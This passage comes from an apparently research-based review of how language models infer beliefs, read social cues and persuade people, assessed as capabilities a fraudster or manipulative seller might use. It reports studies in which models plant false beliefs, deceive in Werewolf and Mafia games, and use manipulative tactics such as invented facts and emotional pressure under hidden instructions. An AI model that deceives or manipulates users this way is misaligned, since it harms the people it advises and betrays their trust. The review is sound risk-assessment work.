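The first component barely distinguishes beliefs from reality. When the researchers located it using answers about beliefs, changing it also changed answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of the full effect. To test the second component, they copied it from a sentence about a different object in a different colour. Every time, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, not to the colour in the other sentence. Removing this component from OLMo 2 7B reduced the model's accuracy about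 beliefs from 96% to zero.

These results came from base models given a few worked examples in the prompt, so pretraining had supplied the mechanism. *Mechanist* (2026) supports this, reporting that "belief heads" formed during the pretraining of a small Pythia model as it became better at distinguishing beliefs from facts. *Mechanist* tested beliefs that the text states outright. Pythia may be able to keep a stated belief separate from the facts but not infer one from who was in the room, which would explain why it failed on the wine story.

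Steele and colleagues tested that inference too. They told the models that two characters had painted the same cup in different colours and that an observer had seen only one of them. Swapping which painter the observer saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases. Models from three families with 3 billion parameters couldn't do this reliably, but models with 7 billion could. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes.

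### Whether general machinery is enough

People appear to solve these tasks differently. Sahin and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which the right temporoparietal junction responded more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Many researchers take this as evidence that people have brain mechanisms specialised for thinking about minds.

A model that uses general machinery may still have the skill. If it predicts correctly where Alice will go, a fraudster could use the prediction, even if the model would handle a photograph in the same way. The result also suggests that simple false-belief tasks don't require a specialised faculty, even if people use one.

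A general signal that some belief is out of date isn't enough when several people hold different beliefs, because the model also has to identify whose belief it is. OLMo 2 may have made its mistake about Marta by detecting David's outdated belief and attributing it to her. But this is a guess, because Sahin and colleagues studied other models and didn't test stories that require keeping two characters' beliefs apart.

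They also didn't test whether the same heads handle intentions, desires or beliefs that change several times. A customer may hear about a fault, accept the seller's explanation, and start doubting again after talking to a mechanic. A model would have to track each of these changes, whereas in the truck story Alice's belief goes out of date only once.

### What a test score shows

Models may have been trained on the tests, especially the classic stories that psychologists have published many times. New stories avoid this problem only until they are published. Trott and colleagues reused passages that had been public since 2023, so the newer models in their sample could have trained on them. The average score was 56%, so any such training can't have helped much.

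Shortcuts are a separate problem, because a model can use them on a story it has never seen. In tests by Steele and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 94% of second-order questions correctly when the prompt mentioned only one colour, which it could simply copy. When the prompt mentioned two colours, it got 28%, worse than choosing between them at random. The larger models' success is more convincing because their prompts included two colours and presented the sentences in random order.

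Altering a familiar story can reveal that a model relies on shortcuts, but the model may also fail for other reasons. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Pi and colleagues examined models' mistakes on Ullman's stories in 2025 and found that many occurred because the models lacked knowledge about the physical world. A model that has learned only from text may not infer that someone holding a transparent bag can see the popcorn inside. When the researchers stated such facts explicitly, many of the mistakes disappeared. This supports the view that the models can reason about beliefs, but it doesn't make them more useful to a fraudster, who also needs to know what the victim can see.

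Models did even worse on harder generated stories in a 2025 study that Sahin and colleagues cite, where accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B. The method searched for stories that would be difficult for models, so these figures don't show how often models would fail on ordinary ones. Strachan and colleagues found that adults sometimes fail altered versions too, which is a reason to test people on the same alterations before concluding that models reason differently.

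A broader objection is that these tests may measure theory of mind in people and something else in models. When a child passes a false-belief task, psychologists take it as a sign of a wider ability that the child also uses at home and at school. A model that passes may have little of that ability outside the test. The inference isn't entirely secure for people either. Rivière and colleagues cite research showing that scores on the task are of limited use in predicting other measures of social understanding.

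The studies of mechanism are some evidence against memorisation. If models had only memorised false-belief stories, a signal taken from photographs probably wouldn't have changed their answers about Alice. OLMo 2 also learned in a somewhat sensible order, since it could generally report where objects were before it could report what people believed about them. But its confusion about Marta suggests that it has a collection of partly separate abilities, and Rivière and colleagues don't think that text alone had given the models they studied a robust understanding of beliefs.

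Another reply is that theory of mind may take different forms. Keller and Eisenmann cite researchers who point out that it varies with culture and neurological differences among people, and who expect it to take a different form in models. A model might be excellent at detecting sarcasm but poor at working out what someone across a room can see. Detecting sarcasm matters more for persuasion by text message.

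All of these stories give the reader the important facts in a few sentences, including who left the room. Customers seldom say what they don't know, so a persuader has to infer it from their questions and hesitations. Bawatneh and colleagues found that most models were less accurate at labelling beliefs that a story only implied, and that their lists of beliefs were often worse for stories involving hints, jokes or sarcasm. The reader of a story also takes no part in the events, which is one reason Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play games against opponents who responded to the models' choices.

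## Acting on what others believe

Story-based tests of belief only require an answer to a question, but a persuader has to act on the answer. In *Position*, an argument about how to test language models, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Psychologists rarely test people for the two separately, because they assume that someone who can predict another person will use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for models.

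### Predicting a move without answering it

Their example is rock, paper, scissors. A model plays 100 rounds against an opponent that makes the same move every time, such as rock. Riemer and colleagues scored the model's play by its average regret:

$$\text{regret per round} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *r* is the model's reward in a round (1 for a win, 0 for a tie, −1 for a loss) and *r*\* is the reward of the best possible player. The best player wins every round, so a player who chooses at random has an expected regret of 1.

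In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 70B, a base model from 2023, predicted 96.8% of its opponent's moves. Playing the winning move against each prediction would have given it a regret of 0.05. Its actual regret was 0.97, because it chose the three moves about equally often and could play scissors even when it predicted rock. A simple learning program with no language model had a regret of 0.08.

Choosing each move equally often is the safe strategy against a clever opponent, and the model may have learned this from text about the game. But when Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what the opponent was about to play, its regret was still 0.24, so not knowing the next move was only part of the problem.

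The chat version of Llama 2 70B predicted moves slightly less well (92.1%) than the base model and played slightly better (a regret of 0.86). That would make sense if pretraining teaches models to predict moves and post-training teaches them to choose their own, but the difference in play is within the margin of error. A later 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason predicted only 64% of moves but played much better, with a regret of 0.07. Against an opponent that reacted to its moves, as people do, its regret rose to 0.91.

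Larger models have shown the same gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a game in which two players want to end up at the same event but prefer different ones. GPT-4 could explain that the players should take turns, but it didn't take turns when it played.

### Planning what someone will believe

Deceiving someone requires producing a belief, not just responding to one they already have. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) adapted the false-belief task by giving models a belief to produce in a character, rather than asking them what the character believed. One goal was for Olivia to be in the cafeteria, believing the laptop was in the break room when it was really in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception.

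The models could only send characters in and out of rooms, move objects, put them in containers or take them out, and change an object's state, such as a laptop's charge. They couldn't persuade characters by talking to them. Some goals were second-order, such as making Liam wrong about what Olivia believes. The test had 120 sets of goals, each in five settings such as a hospital and a hotel, making 600 tasks. Of these, 440 involved a false belief. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goals come true and asked the models questions about it, which makes it possible to compare how well they answer with how well they act.

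| | Produced the false belief | Answered every question about the matching story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| People | 55% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at the questions but produced fewer than half as many false beliefs as GPT-5. GPT-5 had no significant gap between its question and task scores, but it completed 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong and failed 62 whose questions it got right. A model's answers are therefore an unreliable guide to what it can do, even when its average scores match.

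Hiding things was the main difficulty. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, achieved 88% of the goals that involved only true beliefs, about as many as GPT-5 and the human participants. Letting someone watch is enough to give them a true belief, but giving them a false one also requires controlling what they don't see. Claude 3 Haiku managed that once in 440 attempts.

Performance fell as tasks combined more goals. GPT-5 completed only 60% to 70% of false-belief tasks with three or more goals. Models' results also varied more between settings than people's did, even though the underlying problems were the same at a wedding reception as in a government building. This suggests that the models relied partly on associations with particular words.

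GPT-5's lead over people is less impressive than it looks. The 40 participants were online workers who had passed two practice tasks, and they dragged figures around a screen while the models worked in text. Slater and colleagues note that people with more expertise or motivation might do better. More importantly, the characters always went where they were sent, whereas a real person might ask why someone wanted them out of the room.

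### Games among models

Other players make planning harder because they have aims of their own. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) put two to four agents run by language models in a simulated house. Each agent knew things the others didn't, could enter only some rooms and could send only a few messages. In one task, an agent knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43, in a kitchen it couldn't enter. That agent spent 15 turns on other jobs, while a second agent guessed cabinet 40 and told a third to put the frame there. The first agent sent the right number on turn 16, too late to help.

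On the hard set of tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, and single attempts succeeded 3% to 8% of the time. Yet the models correctly answered an average of 45% of questions about what the other agents knew. Juneja and colleagues had removed tasks that agents failed even with all the secrets revealed, so difficulty acting in the simulated house is unlikely to explain the failures. In a sample of 40 failures, they traced 37 to problems such as withholding information or messaging the wrong agent.

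The size of the gap is partly due to how the tasks were made. The hard set was generated from example tasks, 90% of which a group of three current models had failed. Two of those models were among the seven tested, so the process selected for failures of action. For the standard set, the group had failed 80% of the example tasks, and Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of the resulting tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. The result shows that many models coordinate badly, but not that models in general answer questions better than they act.

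Half of the tasks gave agents private goals as well as shared ones, and some agents were very bad at scheming. One group was supposed to leave a fridge open, but an agent with a private goal of keeping it closed announced the conflict in its first message, which gave the others a chance to stop it. Developers train models to be open with the people they work with, and a model may carry that habit into a game where it is a disadvantage, so this behavior may not reflect a lack of skill.

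In social-deduction games such as Mafia, also called Werewolf, a few players hide their membership of a hostile team while the rest try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games among copies of GPT-4o with 28 among people. GPT-4 Turbo read each transcript without the roles and guessed who the two mafia members were. It found at least one of them in 52% of the model transcripts and 59% of the human ones, compared with about 40% for random guessing.

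Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people, but their evidence is weak. They counted each game several times, once for each day of play, and a six-point difference over so few games could easily be chance. On the fourth day, the models were easier to catch than the people. The models' messages also averaged 110 words and the people's six, so the detector was given very different text. The GPT-4o players only had to blend in with other copies of GPT-4o.

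Models talk differently when they play a hostile role. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, studied 150 games of Chinese Werewolf among 12 models. Five judge models, given one statement at a time, told ordinary werewolves from ordinary villagers 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human raters who didn't know the roles found that werewolves defended themselves at greater length than the situation called for. In a separate test, six models told to sound like villagers while writing speeches as werewolves still used more words expressing certainty than when they wrote as villagers. Cui and colleagues warn that a role is not the same as a lie, since a werewolf may tell the truth and a villager may be mistaken. Werewolves also know who their teammates are, which could change how they talk even when they aren't trying to deceive.

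Wins are a poor measure of skill in these games because a weak player can have strong teammates. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran about 31,500 Werewolf games and estimated each model's contribution in each role. But all the players were models, so one that fools the others may be exploiting habits that people don't share, such as the excessive agreeableness that Hong and colleagues had to correct in their simulated donors.

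### Bargaining with people

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models against people who had reasons to resist. Business school students who had taken a negotiation course bargained with GPT-5 in writing for up to six rounds. The researchers measured how the two sides divided the surplus, which is the combined value of a deal beyond what they would get by walking away.

In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took about 60% of the surplus. But it was always the buyer, so some of its advantage may have come from the role. In 40 negotiations over a job offer with several terms, roles were assigned at random, and the students negotiating against GPT-5 had just had a lesson on this kind of bargaining. The students took 54%, which was not significantly different from an even split.

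So a model can negotiate about as well as trained people who push back, but this doesn't show how well it adjusts to them. A negotiator who opens with an extreme offer and concedes slowly can get a good price without learning anything about the other side. Comparing GPT-5 with a script that makes the same concessions whatever the student writes could show how much of its performance comes from adjusting.

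Zhu and colleagues also had models record what the other side seemed to want, then plan their next step, before each message. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 negotiated a job offer, this routine raised the value they created together from 80% to 90% of the maximum. Pairs of students averaged 87%. GPT-5 was already at 96% and hardly improved. Part of the gap between inferring what others want and acting on it therefore seems to come from lacking a routine, which a developer can supply in a prompt. The strongest models may no longer need one.

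### Measuring manipulation in conversation

*CogManip* tests whether models use manipulative strategies when they give advice. Its 1,000 scenarios cover topics such as shopping, loneliness and career choices. Thirteen models played the assistant, with a hidden instruction stating their main objective, and GPT-4o played a user with a specified personality and weaknesses. After four turns, GPT-4o also scored each of the 15 strategies from 0 to 10 and rated from 0 to 1 how well the user had kept their independent judgement.

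Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 had average total scores above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite similar general ability, so more capable models don't always manipulate more. The researchers also gave two of the models extra instructions, such as to make the user more dependent. DeepSeek V3.2 then used more emotional pressure, while GPT-5.4's effect on the simulated user barely changed.

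Models tended to blur or reframe the issue early in the conversation, invent facts and authorities in the middle, and apply emotional pressure towards the end. This order could reflect a plan that adjusts to the user, but it could also be how such conversations usually go, since it is hard to exploit a user's attachment before it has formed.

Higher manipulation scores correlated strongly with lower resistance scores (−0.89), but a model, not a person, played the victim. The same model gave both scores and read the assistant's private reasoning as well as its replies, so a manipulative plan may have lowered the resistance score even when the plan didn't work.

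Evidence from real people suggests this assumption is unsafe. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,035 people in the US and the UK who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In most conditions, the chatbot had a hidden aim that was either benign or harmful, such as selling something. Some versions also had the person's profile. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation of 5 to 10 exchanges.

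Shen and colleagues then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to the transcripts. Almost none of the scores correlated reliably with how much people's beliefs had changed. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. How manipulative a conversation looks is therefore a poor predictor of its effect, which is a problem for any benchmark that scores only the text.

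Four models did better when asked to predict the change directly, by estimating a person's second rating from the conversation and the first rating. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, which still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people. Its typical error (root-mean-square error) was 20 points. The changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been almost as accurate. Giving the models people's demographics and personality scores didn't consistently help.

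This is a harder test than predicting where a character will look for the wine, and the models, all of them old by late 2026, did much worse on it. People reading the same transcripts might do no better. But the models could read every reply before making their estimate, an advantage that a persuader lacks. A persuader choosing between two messages has to predict how a particular person would respond to each, which the study didn't test.

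The GPT-4o experiment also did not test whether the model changed its approach when a participant resisted. It could not show whether the new beliefs lasted, because participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation. Keeping up a deception for weeks also requires remembering what each person has heard, and the agents in the simulated house often lost track of who knew what within about 20 turns. Newer models may do better, but none of these experiments brought the same person back for a second conversation.

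## Learning social cues from video and speech

A car seller can notice how long a customer takes to answer, whether their voice drops, and whether they are looking at the car or the door. Text leaves out gaze, posture, facial movement, pitch and pauses, and a saved transcript often leaves out the timing of replies.

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people could tell friends from strangers after watching silent video or hearing a short stretch of audio. Friends and strangers differ in how quickly they reply to each other, and friends laugh together more often. In one experiment, people heard one side of a phone call and judged, better than chance, whether the speaker was talking to a close male friend or a casual one. They relied on how the speaker talked rather than on the words. In another study, listeners could still judge the quality of a relationship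 after researchers had digitally removed the words.

A combination of cues can also mean something that no single cue does. *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, a 2026 test that uses video of small children and their caregivers, gives the example of a child's gaze, a pointing finger and the caregiver's answering look. Each is easy to identify, but all three are needed to show that the child and caregiver are attending to the same thing together.

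Some parts of manipulation depend on these cues more than others. Face to face, a seller needs them to work out the customer's state of mind and to notice that an approach is failing, because people often show doubt before they voice it. Carrying out a plan in speech also takes the right tone and timing. Choosing whether to offer a discount or a test drive, or remembering weeks later what one told the customer, depends more on knowledge and memory. In a text chat, a human seller can't see the customer either, so a model that can't read faces is at no disadvantage.

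### How models learn from recordings of people

One way to train a model on video is to hide part of each clip and have the model predict what is missing. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2025) describes V-JEPA 2, which learned this way from about a million hours of video. It predicts a numerical summary of the missing part instead of every pixel. Such a model might learn that people usually look up when someone asks them a question. As with text, the training rewards only correct prediction.

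Another method is to train a model to match images or clips to written descriptions. What the model learns then depends partly on what the writers thought worth mentioning. A writer may mention that two people are talking but not that one of them hesitated before answering.

A model can also learn to produce one person's behaviour in a conversation from the other person's. *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Meta built for this purpose. It contains 4,065 hours of conversation between pairs of people, with 4,284 participants and nearly 65,000 interactions of about 2 to 10 minutes each. In about two-thirds of the material, ordinary people respond to prompts, such as a request to describe a time when someone criticised them unfairly. Roughly half of these pairs already knew each other. In the remaining third or so of the material, the participants,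 mostly actors, improvise scenes that would be rare in a laboratory or unethical to provoke, such as bullying and competitive negotiation.

Meta's models generate one person's movements from the speech of both people and, optionally, the other person's face and body movements. During training, a model learns to turn random noise gradually into the movements the person really made. It can learn when listeners nod, or that they tend to return a smile. *DyaPlex*, a 2026 model that generates speech and movement, used 3,435 hours of the same recordings.

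The dataset would be a poor source for learning manipulation. Moderators kept participants away from overt political debate and other sensitive topics. The aggressive behaviour is mostly acted, so a model may learn how actors imagine a bully. Participants described their own thoughts and feelings at only 751 moments, which cover 1.1 hours. The gaze data is also incomplete, because the recordings don't show where the two people were in relation to each other. When the researchers put two generated figures face to face, the figures didn't necessarily make eye contact.

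### People and models watching the same clips

In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (2025), Garcia, McMahon and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested more than 350 models on 250 three-second clips of everyday social scenes. At least ten people had rated each clip on questions such as how much the people in it were communicating. For each model, the researchers fitted a simple formula that predicted these ratings from the model's internal representation of the clips. They fitted the formula on 200 clips and tested it on the other 50.

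Image and video models processed the clips directly. Language models couldn't, so they received people's sentence descriptions of them. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual ratings for the image model and the language model with the best overall averages.

| What people rated | Image model | Language model with human captions |
|---|---|---|
| How much the people face each other | 0.78 | 0.53 |
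| How much they are communicating | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| How far they are acting together | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| How pleasant the scene is | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How intense it is | 0.39 | 0.68 |

Image models were best at judging the layout of a scene, and a language model scored highest on every social and emotional rating. No video model ranked among the 30 best overall, although video models were better than the others at predicting activity in some brain regions that respond to moving social scenes. Most models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

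The language models worked from descriptions in which a person had already put the important part of each clip into words, often by writing that people were "talking". Their lead shows that the vision models were missing something that people notice in three seconds and can express in a sentence, but it doesn't show that text is enough for social perception.

Garcia and Isik then showed people three of the clips at a time and asked which was the odd one out. The similarities that V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of the predictive model, found between clips accounted for 5.8% of the variation in people's judgements. The best language model, working from captions, accounted for 13.4%. Because people weren't fully consistent, a perfect model could have reached only about 21%. After fine-tuning on people's judgements of 200 clips, V-JEPA 2.1 reached 16.5% on the 50 clips it hadn't trained on.

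The video contained most of the information people were using, but learning to predict video hadn't led the model to organise social scenes as people do. Tens of thousands of judgements from 245 people were enough to change that. This gives some support to the view that a learner can get social perception from recordings, though the model also needed people to tell it what mattered, which they could do without interacting with it.

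### Whether newer models have caught up

The models in the Johns Hopkins comparison were specialised and are now old. Early general models that accept images did better. *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, a study of film scenes, found that GPT-4V's ratings of social features resembled people's, though less closely for features viewers have to infer.

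Girard and colleagues tested 26 newer models on 96 clips from Seamless Interaction, each 20 seconds long. In every clip, two speakers discussed a question such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Models and human participants had to say whether the speakers already knew each other, which was true of half the pairs. About 90 participants took each version of the test.

| Format | Average person | Majority vote of people | Best model |
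|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 50% | 51% | 56% |
| Audio | 56% | 64% | 67% |
| Video with sound | 61% | 72% | 67% |

The transcript alone helped neither people nor models, since even the best model's score of 56% could be due to chance. Adding sound helped both people and the best models, but only people improved further when they could also see the pair.

The best model did not differ significantly from the majority vote in any format, but this comparison overstates the models' ability. Only three of the 26 models, all from Google, did reliably better than chance in any format, and picking the best of so many favours models that scored well by chance. The top model on video also recognised 92% of strangers but only 42% of acquaintances, whereas the majority vote was about equally good at both. Girard and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to answer "strangers" rather than a weaker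 ability to tell the pairs apart.

Models have more trouble tracking changes during an interaction. *MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on recordings of Werewolf games and videos from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. The questions covered who was speaking, to whom, and how this changed. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, scoring 66% on the main questions but only 47% on those about change. When someone stopped talking to the camera wearer and turned to another person, Gemini identified the change 14% of the time. On the simpler question of whether anything had changed, no model did much better than guessing. An AI seller with this weakness might keep talking while the customer turns to ask their partner whether they should leave.

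After training on labelled recordings, Gemma 4 12B, a much smaller model, rose from 33% to 71% on the main questions about change, well above Argon. The test clips were new to it but came from the same collections as the training clips, so it may partly have learned patterns specific to those collections. Another of the models gained only about six points from training when matching a remark to the person who made it.

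Ravi, Bargum and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Social Signal Bench* with signals that matter to sellers, including hesitation, scepticism and interest. They initially chose these signals for sales training, and their test includes recorded sales calls. After training on labelled clips, open models with 7 billion parameters beat the leading general models on video and matched them on audio. The general models' weakness therefore seems to come at least partly from a lack of suitable labels, which developers can buy without letting a model practise on people.

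Recognising a signal is different from predicting a reaction. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models the profiles of real participants and asked how exciting, dramatic or novel each person would find a short video. The ratings from Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni agreed with the participants' own only to a limited degree, and were too low on average and too close to the middle of the scale. A model that predicts moderate reactions from everyone would be bad at choosing which video to show to whom.

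### How much a face reveals

Better models and more labels may not be enough if the cues are ambiguous. The raters for Social Signal Bench had degrees in behavioural or social science and were trained for the task. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.19 for interest, 0.23 for scepticism and 0.33 for uncertainty. They disagreed more about when a signal started and stopped than about whether it was there. The labels also record what the raters thought they saw, which may not be what the person felt.

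Charles Darwin argued that facial expressions of emotion are innate. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review of the field, explains that later theorists proposed a small set of basic emotions, each with its own recognisable expression. If that were right, a system with enough video could learn to read feelings from faces almost as it would read words.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that involved 13 kinds of emotion. Only the expressions for fear, happiness and surprise were even moderately consistent and distinctive. People also interpreted the photographs differently when they knew the scenario. Posed photographs omit movement, but one would expect actors to show feelings more clearly than most people do.

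*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* gives a more favourable picture, based on thousands of reactions to 2,185 emotional videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers could use people's facial reactions to a video to predict very accurately the average feeling it produced, and facial movements had largely the same meaning across cultures. But individuals varied widely, and many expressions were subtler in Japan.

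The two findings are compatible, because averaging over many viewers cancels out much of the variation between individuals. An advertiser testing a film on a thousand people could learn a lot from their faces, but a seller has only one customer to read. Suppose 100 customers are annoyed and 300 are merely concentrating, and that 60% of the annoyed customers and 30% of the concentrating ones frown. Then 60 annoyed customers and 90 concentrating ones will frown, so a frown means annoyance only 40% of the time. More video of frowns would help a model estimate that 40% more precisely, but not determine whether a particular frowning customer is annoyed.

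Context can help a model interpret an ambiguous frown, for example if it appears just after the seller names the price. A persuader may not need to know what the customer feels. If customers who frown at the price usually leave within a minute, a model can learn that from recordings that show them leaving. Human sellers face the same ambiguity in faces, so it limits both people and machines and doesn't by itself give people an advantage.

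### Persuading by voice and video

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites two recent studies that suggest non-verbal cues are not essential to influence. Both were large enough to detect modest effects. One found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, whereas video should have a large advantage if non-verbal cues were essential. In the other, adding attentive, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

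Arguments may matter more than manner in persuading people about politics. A voice or a face may matter much more to someone deciding whether to send money to a person they met online, partly because it seems to prove that the person is real. An avatar could have that effect without reading any cues from the victim. To find out what reading cues adds, researchers could have two versions of the same model talk to people aloud, one that hears their voices and one that gets only a transcript.

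## How well language models persuade people

To measure persuasion, researchers usually ask people to rate how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. A change in one person's rating is weak evidence of persuasion, because people's answers also shift when nobody has argued with them. So researchers randomly assign people to either a persuasive conversation or a control conversation about something neutral. If both groups start at an average of 45, and the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group at 46, the effect is 12 points. Random assignment also rules out the confounding that makes ordinary records of persuasion misleading.

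The 12-point effect is an average, so everyone may have moved by 12 points, or one person in five may have moved by 60 while the rest did not move.

### Models against skilled persuaders

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. This is a weak comparison, since political advertisements usually have small effects. Kobi Hackenburg, Caroline Wagner and colleagues used a much stronger one in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where the human persuaders included world champion debaters. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees.

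In three of the experiments, persuaders argued for one of ten positions on UK policy in a text chat. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell the people being persuaded whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
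|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Online workers with no preparation | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected laypeople | The best of 1,154 workers in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better in major international competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
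| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the groups of human persuaders except the ordinary laypeople competed for a top prize of £1,000, and the selected laypeople and debaters earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI's results. The debaters chose the ten policy positions, but the AI was still more persuasive on every one. Of the persuadees who started out opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

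No individual person had an estimated effect as high as the AI's average. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average. Because most people had few conversations, the researchers adjusted extreme results towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. But without that adjustment, only 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than expected by chance.

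The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the persuadee. They could also pick any point in those conversations and see what the AI would have said. Afterwards, they wrote 19% longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. Each debater had about 20 earlier conversations to review, and people's ratings vary so much that it would be hard to tell from 20 which tactics had helped.

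The differences between the human groups are small. Debaters averaging nearly nine years of competitive experience did only about one point better than online workers selected through a tournament, and canvassers did no better than those workers. Long practice with people therefore seems to give little advantage in this task. However, canvassers practise face to face, and much of what they have learned may be useless in text chat.

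### Volume or skill

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' replies before coaching averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To measure the effect of these differences, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made some of the models write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before each one. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

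The limits also reduced the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and people showed no clear difference in persuasiveness. The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation, and the experiment can't show whether length or speed mattered more because it limited both together. More claims might help because each adds a little, because one of them is likely to suit the person being persuaded, or because a long list makes a case look strong.

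One interpretation of these results is that the AI's advantage has little to do with social skill, and that it overwhelms people with information without needing to understand them. It can draw on a great deal of information and write quickly, but when it has to write at human speed, it is no more persuasive than a person. A debater who could produce 300 well-informed words in a second might do just as well.

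But the debaters were among the best in the world at arguing, had prepared for hours and had watched the AI at work. If a newcomer with no advantage in speed had matched them, most people would call the newcomer an expert. To change a stranger's mind in 55 words, a writer has to choose a suitable argument and answer the objection the stranger has just raised, and fast typing doesn't help with either.

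The coached debaters matched the limited AI's persuasive effect with much less information. The AI's conversations lasted 6.4 exchanges on average and the debaters' lasted 4.7, so the AI wrote roughly 350 words per conversation and the debaters 280. The AI also made more than twice as many claims as the debaters, who made only four or five even after coaching. The debaters may have chosen their arguments better or handled people better. However, persuadees could leave after two exchanges, and keeping them in the conversation longer may itself be a skill.

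Both readings are partly right. Volume explains the AI's lead, but a model that persuades as well as elite debaters in messages of similar length is a competent arguer by any ordinary standard. That competence may still involve little understanding of the person being persuaded. People who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than people who said they had relied on facts, though they chose their own approach, so this comparison has the same weakness as the earlier example of stories and facts. Being a good judge of character may help little in arguments with strangers about policy.

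*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) also found that conversations were more persuasive than a single 200-word message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. But the extra information in a conversation may be enough to explain the difference, as with the fixed cards in the manipulation experiments.

### Donations and empathy

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested donations of real money, because people can change an opinion without giving anything up. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, and gave participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those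 who donated gave more.

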